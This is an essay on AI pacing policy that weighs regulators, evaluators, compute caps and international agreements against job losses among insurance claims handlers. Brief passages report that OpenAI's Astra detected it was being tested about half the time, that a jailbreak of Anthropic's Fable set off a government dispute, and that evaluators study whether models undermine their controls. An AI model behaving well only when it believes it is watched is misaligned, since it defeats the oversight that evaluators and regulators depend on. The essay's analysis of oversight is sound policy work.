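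The state could also see much of what it was regulating. Banks need a licence and send regular accounts to their supervisor, and customs officers can count imports and charge a tariff. Behaviour in a pandemic was harder to monitor, because the police could check whether a shop was open but not who visited a private home. AI adoption inside firms looks similarly hard to monitor, because an insurer can automate a department through software it already rents, without importing a machine or applying for a permit.

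Insurers need a licence, and tax offices know how many people they employ. A cap on automated posts would therefore be easier to enforce in claims departments than in advertising agencies or online shops, which most countries don't license. But payroll records show only that a job has gone. To enforce the cap, an inspector would also have to establish whether the insurer had replaced a claims handler with AI, moved the work abroad or lost customers.

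## Who should make the estimate and take the decision?

The best arrangement is probably for an independent panel to estimate the risk, an elected legislature to choose how much of it to accept, and a regulator to impose the limit. No country has this arrangement for AI, and in most places AI companies do most of the estimating and deciding.

Better evidence can improve the estimate, but it can't settle how much risk is tolerable. An insurer's shareholder and a claims handler could accept the same forecast and still disagree about that.

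Making the estimate and taking the decision overlap a little, because somebody has to decide which harms count. If the panel counted handlers who are out of work but not those who now earn half as much, it would already have made a political choice. The legislature should therefore define the harm before the panel starts work.

British climate policy divides the work similarly. The Climate Change Committee, an independent expert body, recommends a limit on emissions for each five-year period. The government proposes a limit, Parliament votes on it, and ministers must publish their reasons if they depart from the advice. A panel on AI would have much less reliable numbers, but the public could at least see whether a dispute was about the evidence or the acceptable risk.

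### Five candidates

| Candidate | Information | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Best on models, poor on displaced workers | Low | Days | To owners, and to courts after harm |
| Regulator | Good if it can demand records | Moderate | Weeks to months | To ministers and courts |
| Expert panel | Depends on access | High if members have no stake | Months | Weak |
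| Forecasters or markets | Mostly public information | Mixed | Hours to weeks | Only through their record or losses |
| Parliament or citizens' assembly | Depends on advice | Parliament faces lobbying, an assembly less so | Months to years | High for parliament, low for an assembly |

A developer may know months before a release that its new model can settle insurance claims, but it has little idea how many claims handlers could find other work. A labour ministry can estimate that from tax and benefit records. An expert panel would need a legal right to both kinds of information, because otherwise it would have to guess from press releases.

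Forecasters can update an estimate within days, so a panel could use them as a check. Prediction markets, however, would tend to price the risk of social collapse too low. A contract on collapse pays out when banks and courts may have stopped working, so traders have little reason to buy it even if they think collapse is likely.

Amodei complained in June 2026 that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI could go from an amusing toy to something that transforms every area of policy. Such delays are a good reason not to require a vote on each slowdown, but they matter less for the threshold, which legislators could set once and review every few years.

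A citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen residents who hear evidence and make recommendations, could advise them. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens began work in late 2016. In April 2017 it recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in May 2018. An assembly could take that long to consider how much risk to accept, but 180,000 claims handlers would lose their jobs before it could respond.

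### What governments can do now

The European Union has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission decides how to respond, which is close to the division of work described above.

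It is less clear whether the powers cover social disruption. The Act defines systemic risk to include harm to public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", which seems broad enough to cover mass unemployment. But the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. An insurer could argue that its layoffs came from its own staffing decisions and that a much weaker model would have led to the same ones. Job loss also isn't among the four risks that developers must always assess under the 2025 code of practice, which they can follow to show compliance: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Commission might be able to argue that rapid automation is a systemic risk, but a labour minister who wanted a cap on automated posts would be safer with a new law.

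The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord imposes no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

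Trump called this "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord's controls are for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not job loss. Trump has since created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027.

Some American states have gone further. Illinois requires outside audits of leading AI developers. Auditors can catch a company that breaks its own safety rules, but they don't estimate how its products will affect employment. States can also sue. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general called one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Courts are poorly suited to preventing a collapse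 because they mostly act after somebody has been harmed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within an AI company and see much of what its employees see. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic gave office space, company hardware and access similar to its own risk assessors' to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The six can publish their findings without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and details of model design.

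Six people may be far too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. Evaluators with full access to a company's documents could still spend most of their time trying to read them.

The choice of evaluator matters too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing other significant business ties between evaluators and the companies they assess. Their objection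 is reasonable, because an evaluator that hopes to sell the company something else has a reason to be lenient.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the evaluators. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but thought the company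 had retreated from Altman's pledge.

A panel estimating job losses should have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its agreement with OpenAI gives it this right. If the panel lacked it, a company could withhold its sales figures and then advertise the panel's reassuring conclusion.

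These evaluators study model safety, and nobody has asked them to forecast unemployment. They would still be well placed to tell a labour ministry that a model in training can do most of a claims handler's work, perhaps months before insurers could buy it.

### The power to block a model

Anthropic's June framework would let an agency block dangerous models, much as the American aviation regulator can ground unsafe aircraft. Amodei's November proposal also covers models that a company uses only internally. He wants such decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process", to prevent arbitrary and secretive judgements.

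Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that a process can do so much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he replies that contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so immature. He still supports the power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public interest against their own.

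A dispute in June 2026 shows why the process is still worth having. The Trump administration was alarmed by a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's model Fable. According to *AI #173*, an issue of an AI newsletter, officials had heard about it from Amazon. When they called Amodei, he tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down, and they complained that he wasn't taking the matter seriously. Company staff then flew to Washington to resolve the dispute. The demonstration apparently consisted of asking Fable to fix some code, and two other models could easily find the same flaws. A formal process would have required officials to put their reasons in writing and allowed Anthropic to answer them before an independent reviewer, though it would not have settled how dangerous the jailbreak was.

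Lifland's point applies even more strongly to social collapse, which no laboratory test can predict. An agency that must wait for indisputable evidence will never act on a risk of collapse, but letting it act on any plausible fear would allow it to stop whatever it likes. A law could let the agency impose small, temporary limits when the evidence is disputed and require a vote in parliament for large ones.

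### Who gains from a wrong estimate

Suppose a claims handler costs an insurer $50,000 a year and an AI system doing the same work costs a tenth of that. By the end of the first year, insurers following the one-year plan would have automated 180,000 more jobs than a cap of 60,000 allows, saving them another $8.1 billion a year. With only 1 percent of one year's extra savings, or $81 million, they could fund research that made the risk look smaller.

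An insurer could get a low estimate without falsifying anything, by funding several honest economists and publicising the lowest figure. Companies can also write reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined developer couldn't easily game, and notes that Anthropic has one safety framework for California's law and another of its own. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

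Large AI companies may also gain from rules that restrict their rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says Amodei's plan would let incumbents write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He adds that Amodei, who says a lot about aligning AI, doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off.

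Anthropic's June framework addresses part of this criticism. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt. But if compliance cost $25 million a year, it would take 5 percent of revenue from a company that had just reached $500 million and only 0.05 percent from one earning $50 billion. The burden would be heaviest just as a challenger became a serious competitor. This is a reason to scale the duties with a company's size and to keep incumbents from drafting them, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

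Pressure can also push estimates upwards. A regulator who allows a disaster will probably lose her job, whereas hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost if she is too cautious. Claims handlers have a reason to say they can't find work if they know a survey will determine how long the cap lasts. Where it can, the panel should rely on payroll and benefit records, which people have other reasons to keep accurate.

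### Unrest as a strategy

Some opponents of AI might prefer that the risk of unrest stay high. In their *Philosophy of AI* paper *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unrest over lost jobs to win a lasting international ban on research into advanced AI, because they fear that such AI could wipe out humanity.

Sterri and Skjelbred are responding to three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggested using AI accidents to build support for a ban. They object that a company can dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, that a huge one may come too late, and that there may be no warning at all. Mass job loss is harder to explain away. It would also bring in unions and small businesses that take little interest in AI safety, and labour movements may be better at organising across borders than a small group of safety experts.

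The strategy depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear gradually, workers find new ones, governments calm discontent with small concessions, and people who lose out blame themselves for not learning the right skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore conclude that, in the short run, it might make sense to support faster automation and to oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and income support. This is the opposite of Polanyi's aim of slowing change until it was bearable, since campaigners would keep it unbearable until workers revolted.

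Sterri and Skjelbred call such strategies "ethically dubious" and discuss their difficulties. The plan would allow serious harm to workers to prevent a catastrophe that may never come. Unemployed experts might use AI for terrorism. Economic misery could bring authoritarians to power, and they would be less likely to cooperate on a ban. International tension could raise the risk of nuclear war. The movement would need enough automation to alarm workers but not enough to cause chaos, and nobody knows how much that is.

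The campaigners' main defence is that society already treats the harm from automation as permissible, because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. But they want to stop the technology, or at least delay it for a long time, and long-run benefits can't justify workers' losses if the campaigners intend to use those losses to prevent the benefits. Opposing income support is also worse than allowing automation, because it deliberately keeps people poor to make them angry.

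Sterri and Skjelbred also recognise that people who helped to speed up automation would make poor leaders of a revolt against it. The safety movement would have to split into one group that hastened automation and another that organised the workers, and the plan could fail if the public found out. For example, a claims handler who learned that her new allies had lobbied against her unemployment benefit would have good reason to leave them.

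The paper reveals a weakness in any rule that slows AI when unrest rises, though it is not evidence that anyone is carrying out this plan. Such a rule lets people who want a slowdown get one by rioting, and it gives people who want a ban a reason to block measures that would reduce unrest. The number of former handlers who have been out of work for a year is much harder for campaigners to manipulate than the level of unrest.

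### Stability and repression

A government allowed to act to protect social stability can use that power against its critics. China's 2023 rules on generative AI ban content that undermines "social stability" or incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Under a broadly worded rule to prevent social collapse, officials could restrict a chatbot because people were using it to organise a strike, and claim to be preventing a breakdown of order.

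The choice of which harm to limit can make this worse. If the law required the government to keep the risk of riots below 5 percent, the police could meet that limit by arresting union leaders, without helping any handlers find work. The British government ended the Luddites' machine-breaking with soldiers and hangings, which would have been a success under a rule that measured only riots.

Supporters of public control reply that companies are also unaccountable when they set the pace. Anthropic decided for itself to delay its next model, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Those decisions may affect the jobs of people around the world, who could not vote on them or appeal them.

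This is a good argument for some public control, but while a company can put people out of work, a government can also imprison them for complaining. A pacing law should therefore authorise limits on what companies sell or automate and give officials no new powers over speech or protest. It would also help to define the harm as long-term unemployment rather than unrest, because a government can suppress unrest by arresting people, but arrests don't get people back to work. No wording will restrain a government that ignores its courts, and the objection may be decisive in such a country.

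### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. On 24–28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults whether the pace of AI development in the United States is "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Sixty-four percent chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose "too fast".

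The question was about development, so it can't show whether people want slower research, fewer releases or less automation at work. It also didn't mention any downsides of slowing down. Other answers suggest that respondents care a great deal about jobs. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and a similar share said the same about keeping AI under human control. About half said so about promoting innovation.

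*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, describes an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 65 percent of respondents saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. In the same poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot and fears mass layoffs might support a cap on the number of jobs automated but oppose delaying the next chatbot.

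Voters are also unsure whom to trust with the decision. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job. A legislature would have the right to set the threshold, but many people would doubt its judgement, so it is more important that they can see the panel's estimate.

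## What can be slowed, and what if rivals do not slow?

A developer trains a model and releases it, and an insurer buys it and then lays off its claims handlers. A government can intervene at any of these steps, but it protects the handlers more reliably when it intervenes closer to the layoffs. Limits on research are much further away, and their effect depends on how much competing companies and foreign governments cooperate.

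### Limits on layoffs and permits for automation

A limit on layoffs slows dismissals rather than the adoption of AI. American employers with at least 100 workers must already give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and a government could extend the notice or cap the number of dismissals. Even under a complete ban on dismissing claims handlers, insurers could shrink their departments by not replacing the 60,000 who leave in an ordinary year, which is about as fast as the minister's cap of 60,000 automated posts would allow. The ban would be easier to enforce than the cap, because inspectors could count dismissals without establishing whether AI had caused them. But it would also bind an insurer that needed fewer handlers only because it was losing customers, and employers could get round it by pressing people to resign or by hiring through agencies on fixed-term contracts.

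A permit system limits adoption before any job disappears. India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2017 that he would not allow driverless cars because they would take people's jobs, and he repeated this in 2023. Such a ban is easy to enforce, since every car needs registration and the police can see an empty driver's seat. An operator might still evade it by having one employee supervise twenty cars by video and calling that person the driver.

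India's refusal was a weak test because no company was ready to run large numbers of robotaxis in Indian traffic. The refusal also had no end date. A government that wanted a phase-in could license a fixed number of driverless taxis each year, as many cities already do with ordinary ones.

### Taxes on automation

An automation tax slows adoption by making AI more expensive, and tax offices can collect it from the companies that sell AI services. A flat tax on every query would also apply to AI that helps workers, such as a chatbot that helps a nurse write up her notes. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore recommends a tax that rises with the capability of the model, on the assumption that more capable models are more likely to replace workers than to help them. If employment data did not support this assumption, the government would change the tax or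 not impose it.

Companies could avoid the tax by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Suppose an AI service does a claims handler's $50,000 job for $5,000 a year, and an open-weight model does it for $8,000. The tax would have to reach 900 percent to eliminate the insurer's saving, but above 60 percent the insurer would switch to the open-weight model and pay no tax. Lehr and Restrepo's small temporary tax would do little in this case, because it mainly discourages automation that barely saves money.

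### Staged release

A developer can slow deployment through a staged release, giving a model to a few customers first or withholding some of its abilities. OpenAI did both with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 for security reasons. It paused training for just over two weeks before releasing the model to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

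None of this would have helped the claims handlers. A model that refuses to hack computers can still settle insurance claims. If the first few customers included the largest insurers, most handlers could lose their jobs before the public had access.

A company that stages a release voluntarily also decides when to stop waiting. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe.

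A regulator could delay a model's release for longer, but the developer could keep using the model internally. Westover (2026) adds in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that thieves could steal a company's algorithms even if the company never released a dangerous model. He also thinks that blocking only dangerous deployments may mean slowing down too late.

### Waiting periods before AI builds AI

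This kind of waiting period slows capability development by keeping a new model out of AI research. Amodei wants the law to set it at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend it substantially.

In December 2026, Lifland published the AI Futures Project's estimates of what such rules would achieve. If a waiting period of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months. It would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer, probably because each model arrives later and its own waiting period then holds up the next one.

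Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping to it until AI could do nearly all white-collar work would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. In his model, Anthropic's six-week delay to a single pretraining run (the long first stage of training) delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

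These medians come from very wide ranges, and nobody can check them against past data because AI has never automated its own research. Lifland also calls the assumption about coverage generous. Amodei's rule applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by improving a model in many small steps.

Even the longest of these delays is short for a labour market. In five months, about 25,000 of the 300,000 claims handlers would retire or find other work. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested a wait of perhaps nine months.

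Auditors inside the company would have to enforce the rule, and they would face difficult judgements. Anthropic's version exempts work on alignment and security, but an engineer who uses a new model to make training more reliable could plausibly be doing safety work or capability work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between the two.

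### Caps on research computing

Final training runs use only about a tenth of the computing power that AI companies devote to research and development, according to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other work that improves algorithms, so much of the progress would continue if only training runs were capped. Lifland and colleagues would require companies to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

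For a company that now spends half of its computing power on capability research, this would be a tenfold cut. The analysis *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that such a cut would make progress about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. In its model, the slowdown is

*N* = 10^((*ε* + *β*)/(1 + *β*)),

where *ε* measures how strongly research output depends on computing power and *β* how quickly further software improvements become harder to find. With illustrative values of 0.6 and 0.8, *N* is about 6. A tenfold cut then reduces research output only fourfold. The slowdown is bigger than that because a company with less hardware needs better software to reach the same capability, and better software is harder to find.

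The estimate assumes that computing power stops growing, with or without the cut. If the company's total tripled every year, 5 percent of it would equal the old research budget after about two years, so the permitted share would have to keep falling. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models slower growth instead of a cut. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The model excludes the possibility that better software alone could drive further progress, so it may overstate how well such limits work.

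Governments can track chips more easily than ideas, but a company could still split itself into several firms, each with its own cap, or record its experiments as customer use. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers such limits fairly easy to game. To make cheating harder, Lifland and colleagues would have companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so a company that disguised capability work as safety research would be giving it to its competitors.

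### Jobs lost to existing models

If new models were halted, insurers could still keep installing the claims system they already have, and some plans for slowing research would even speed up adoption. If AI companies had to use 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers, they would have more AI to sell and a good reason to cut prices. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, want any pacing to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and ideally to speed it up. That is reasonable if the danger lies in future models, but it would lead insurers to automate sooner.

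A pause in training would protect people whose jobs current models cannot do but better ones could, though how much it helped would depend on its timing. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during a six-month pause, so progress afterwards would be faster than before. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that this faster progress could come when preparation is most useful. For unemployment, that may be when AI is just beginning to displace workers and voters are starting to care. If the pause ended a few months before then, a parliament could have less time to act than without a pause.

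### Competition between companies

Competition already discourages developers from slowing down alone, and automated research could make this worse, according to 80,000 Hours. Today a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do all the work of its researchers, the rival might make several months' progress in that month.

The companies' safety policies allow for rivals that do not slow. In 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A pledge with that exception would not restrain a company in a close race, when it is most tempted to cut corners.

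Anthropic has since slowed a little without waiting for anyone, by delaying its pretraining run from November to January and adopting the 14-day rule. The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders saw neither the original date nor the work the delay was for. It still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

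An agreement among developers would remove the disadvantage of slowing down first, but competition law may forbid it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

### How much of a lead could the United States spend?

An American law can bind every American developer, but not Chinese ones. Chinese models trail the American frontier by about six or seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The article estimates that the true gap is about two months longer, since American companies often wait months to release their best models. The researcher Aaron Scher and his colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

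That estimate may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers get part of their progress from American ones. They train on the output of American models, a practice called distillation, and copy methods that American companies paid to discover. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait another six months to learn from it, so the real gap might barely change.

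Cuts in research computing are riskier. American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and ChinaTalk cites an estimate that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds roughly three months. By that rough measure, halving American research computing would eventually shorten the lead by about three months, and a tenfold cut would shorten it by about eleven. ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States could limit its developers and probably stay ahead is therefore plausible for modest limits, but doubtful for cuts as deep as those in Lifland and colleagues' example.

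Washington could also slow China down. A rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small amount of computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts such rentals at about a fifth of China's computing power, but doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

China's lag also affects how long a staged release can delay job losses. Most Chinese companies release their best models as open weights, as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* explains. Open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier in September 2026, and Chinese models may since have fallen up to nine months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If OpenAI withheld a model that could settle insurance claims, insurers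 could probably download a comparable one within a year.

Even a bigger lead might not persuade American officials to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian), a scholar at the research group GovAI describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would need to be. Nobody had a clear answer. If officials always want a larger lead before slowing down, they will always have an argument against any limit.

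Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's call in September to slow frontier AI development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global AI governance. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei supports tighter controls on chip exports to China. The two governments did agree that month to set up a hotline for AI incidents. Leicht thinks that Congress and the White House may soon limit AI development even without a Chinese deal, if the speed of progress alarms them enough.

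### What an international agreement would require

Domestic limits are quicker to introduce because they don't require inspections of foreign data centres. But Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research at once and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

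The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold for the European Union's extra duties. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.

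To verify this, the coalition would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones, using intelligence agencies, power consumption data and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At a realistic speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 chips would need about two years to complete a banned run. Anyone cheating would therefore need many more chips, which are harder to hide.

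Better algorithms would weaken these limits. If software became ten times as efficient each year, then after two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that takes 10²⁶ today. The agreement therefore also restricts research into algorithms. Carlsmith considers this research much harder to monitor than computing power, and an inspector is less likely to find an idea in a notebook than a warehouse full of chips.

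Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has large drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and investors would lose money. They also see some risk that governments would abuse the controls, though less risk than if the race continues. Carlsmith worries more about the concentration of power, because an agreement that allows some progress under joint supervision could leave advanced AI in very few hands.

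Whether the agreement is worth these drawbacks depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is without it. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance at 0.01 percent would probably find the inspections alone too burdensome.

Scher and colleagues list mass unemployment among the problems that a halt would address, although their agreement deliberately leaves today's AI in use.

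### Can one country limit use on its own?

Limits on local use depend much less on what rivals do. Robotaxis in China do not compete for passengers in Nagpur, and China gains little military advantage if American insurers keep their claims handlers for three more years. The argument that every month counts in the race with China is therefore a weak objection to a cap on automating claims jobs. It has more force against a limit on AI deployment across the whole economy, which would reduce the sales that AI companies use to pay for research.

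A country can protect some work that might otherwise move abroad. An insurer could send its claims to an automated office in another country, but it still needs a licence to sell policies at home. The ministry could attach the cap to that licence and count every domestic claim, wherever the insurer handles it. If handling claims makes up 10 percent of a policy's price and AI cuts that cost by 90 percent, full automation could make policies 9 percent cheaper, but the cap would delay part of that saving for customers.

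The same cap would backfire in an industry that sells abroad. Suppose a call centre serves foreign airlines, and labour makes up 60 percent of its price. A competitor in an unrestricted country that used AI to cut this labour cost by 90 percent could charge 54 percent less. The airlines would move their contracts, and the call centre's workers could lose their jobs sooner than if their employer had automated gradually.
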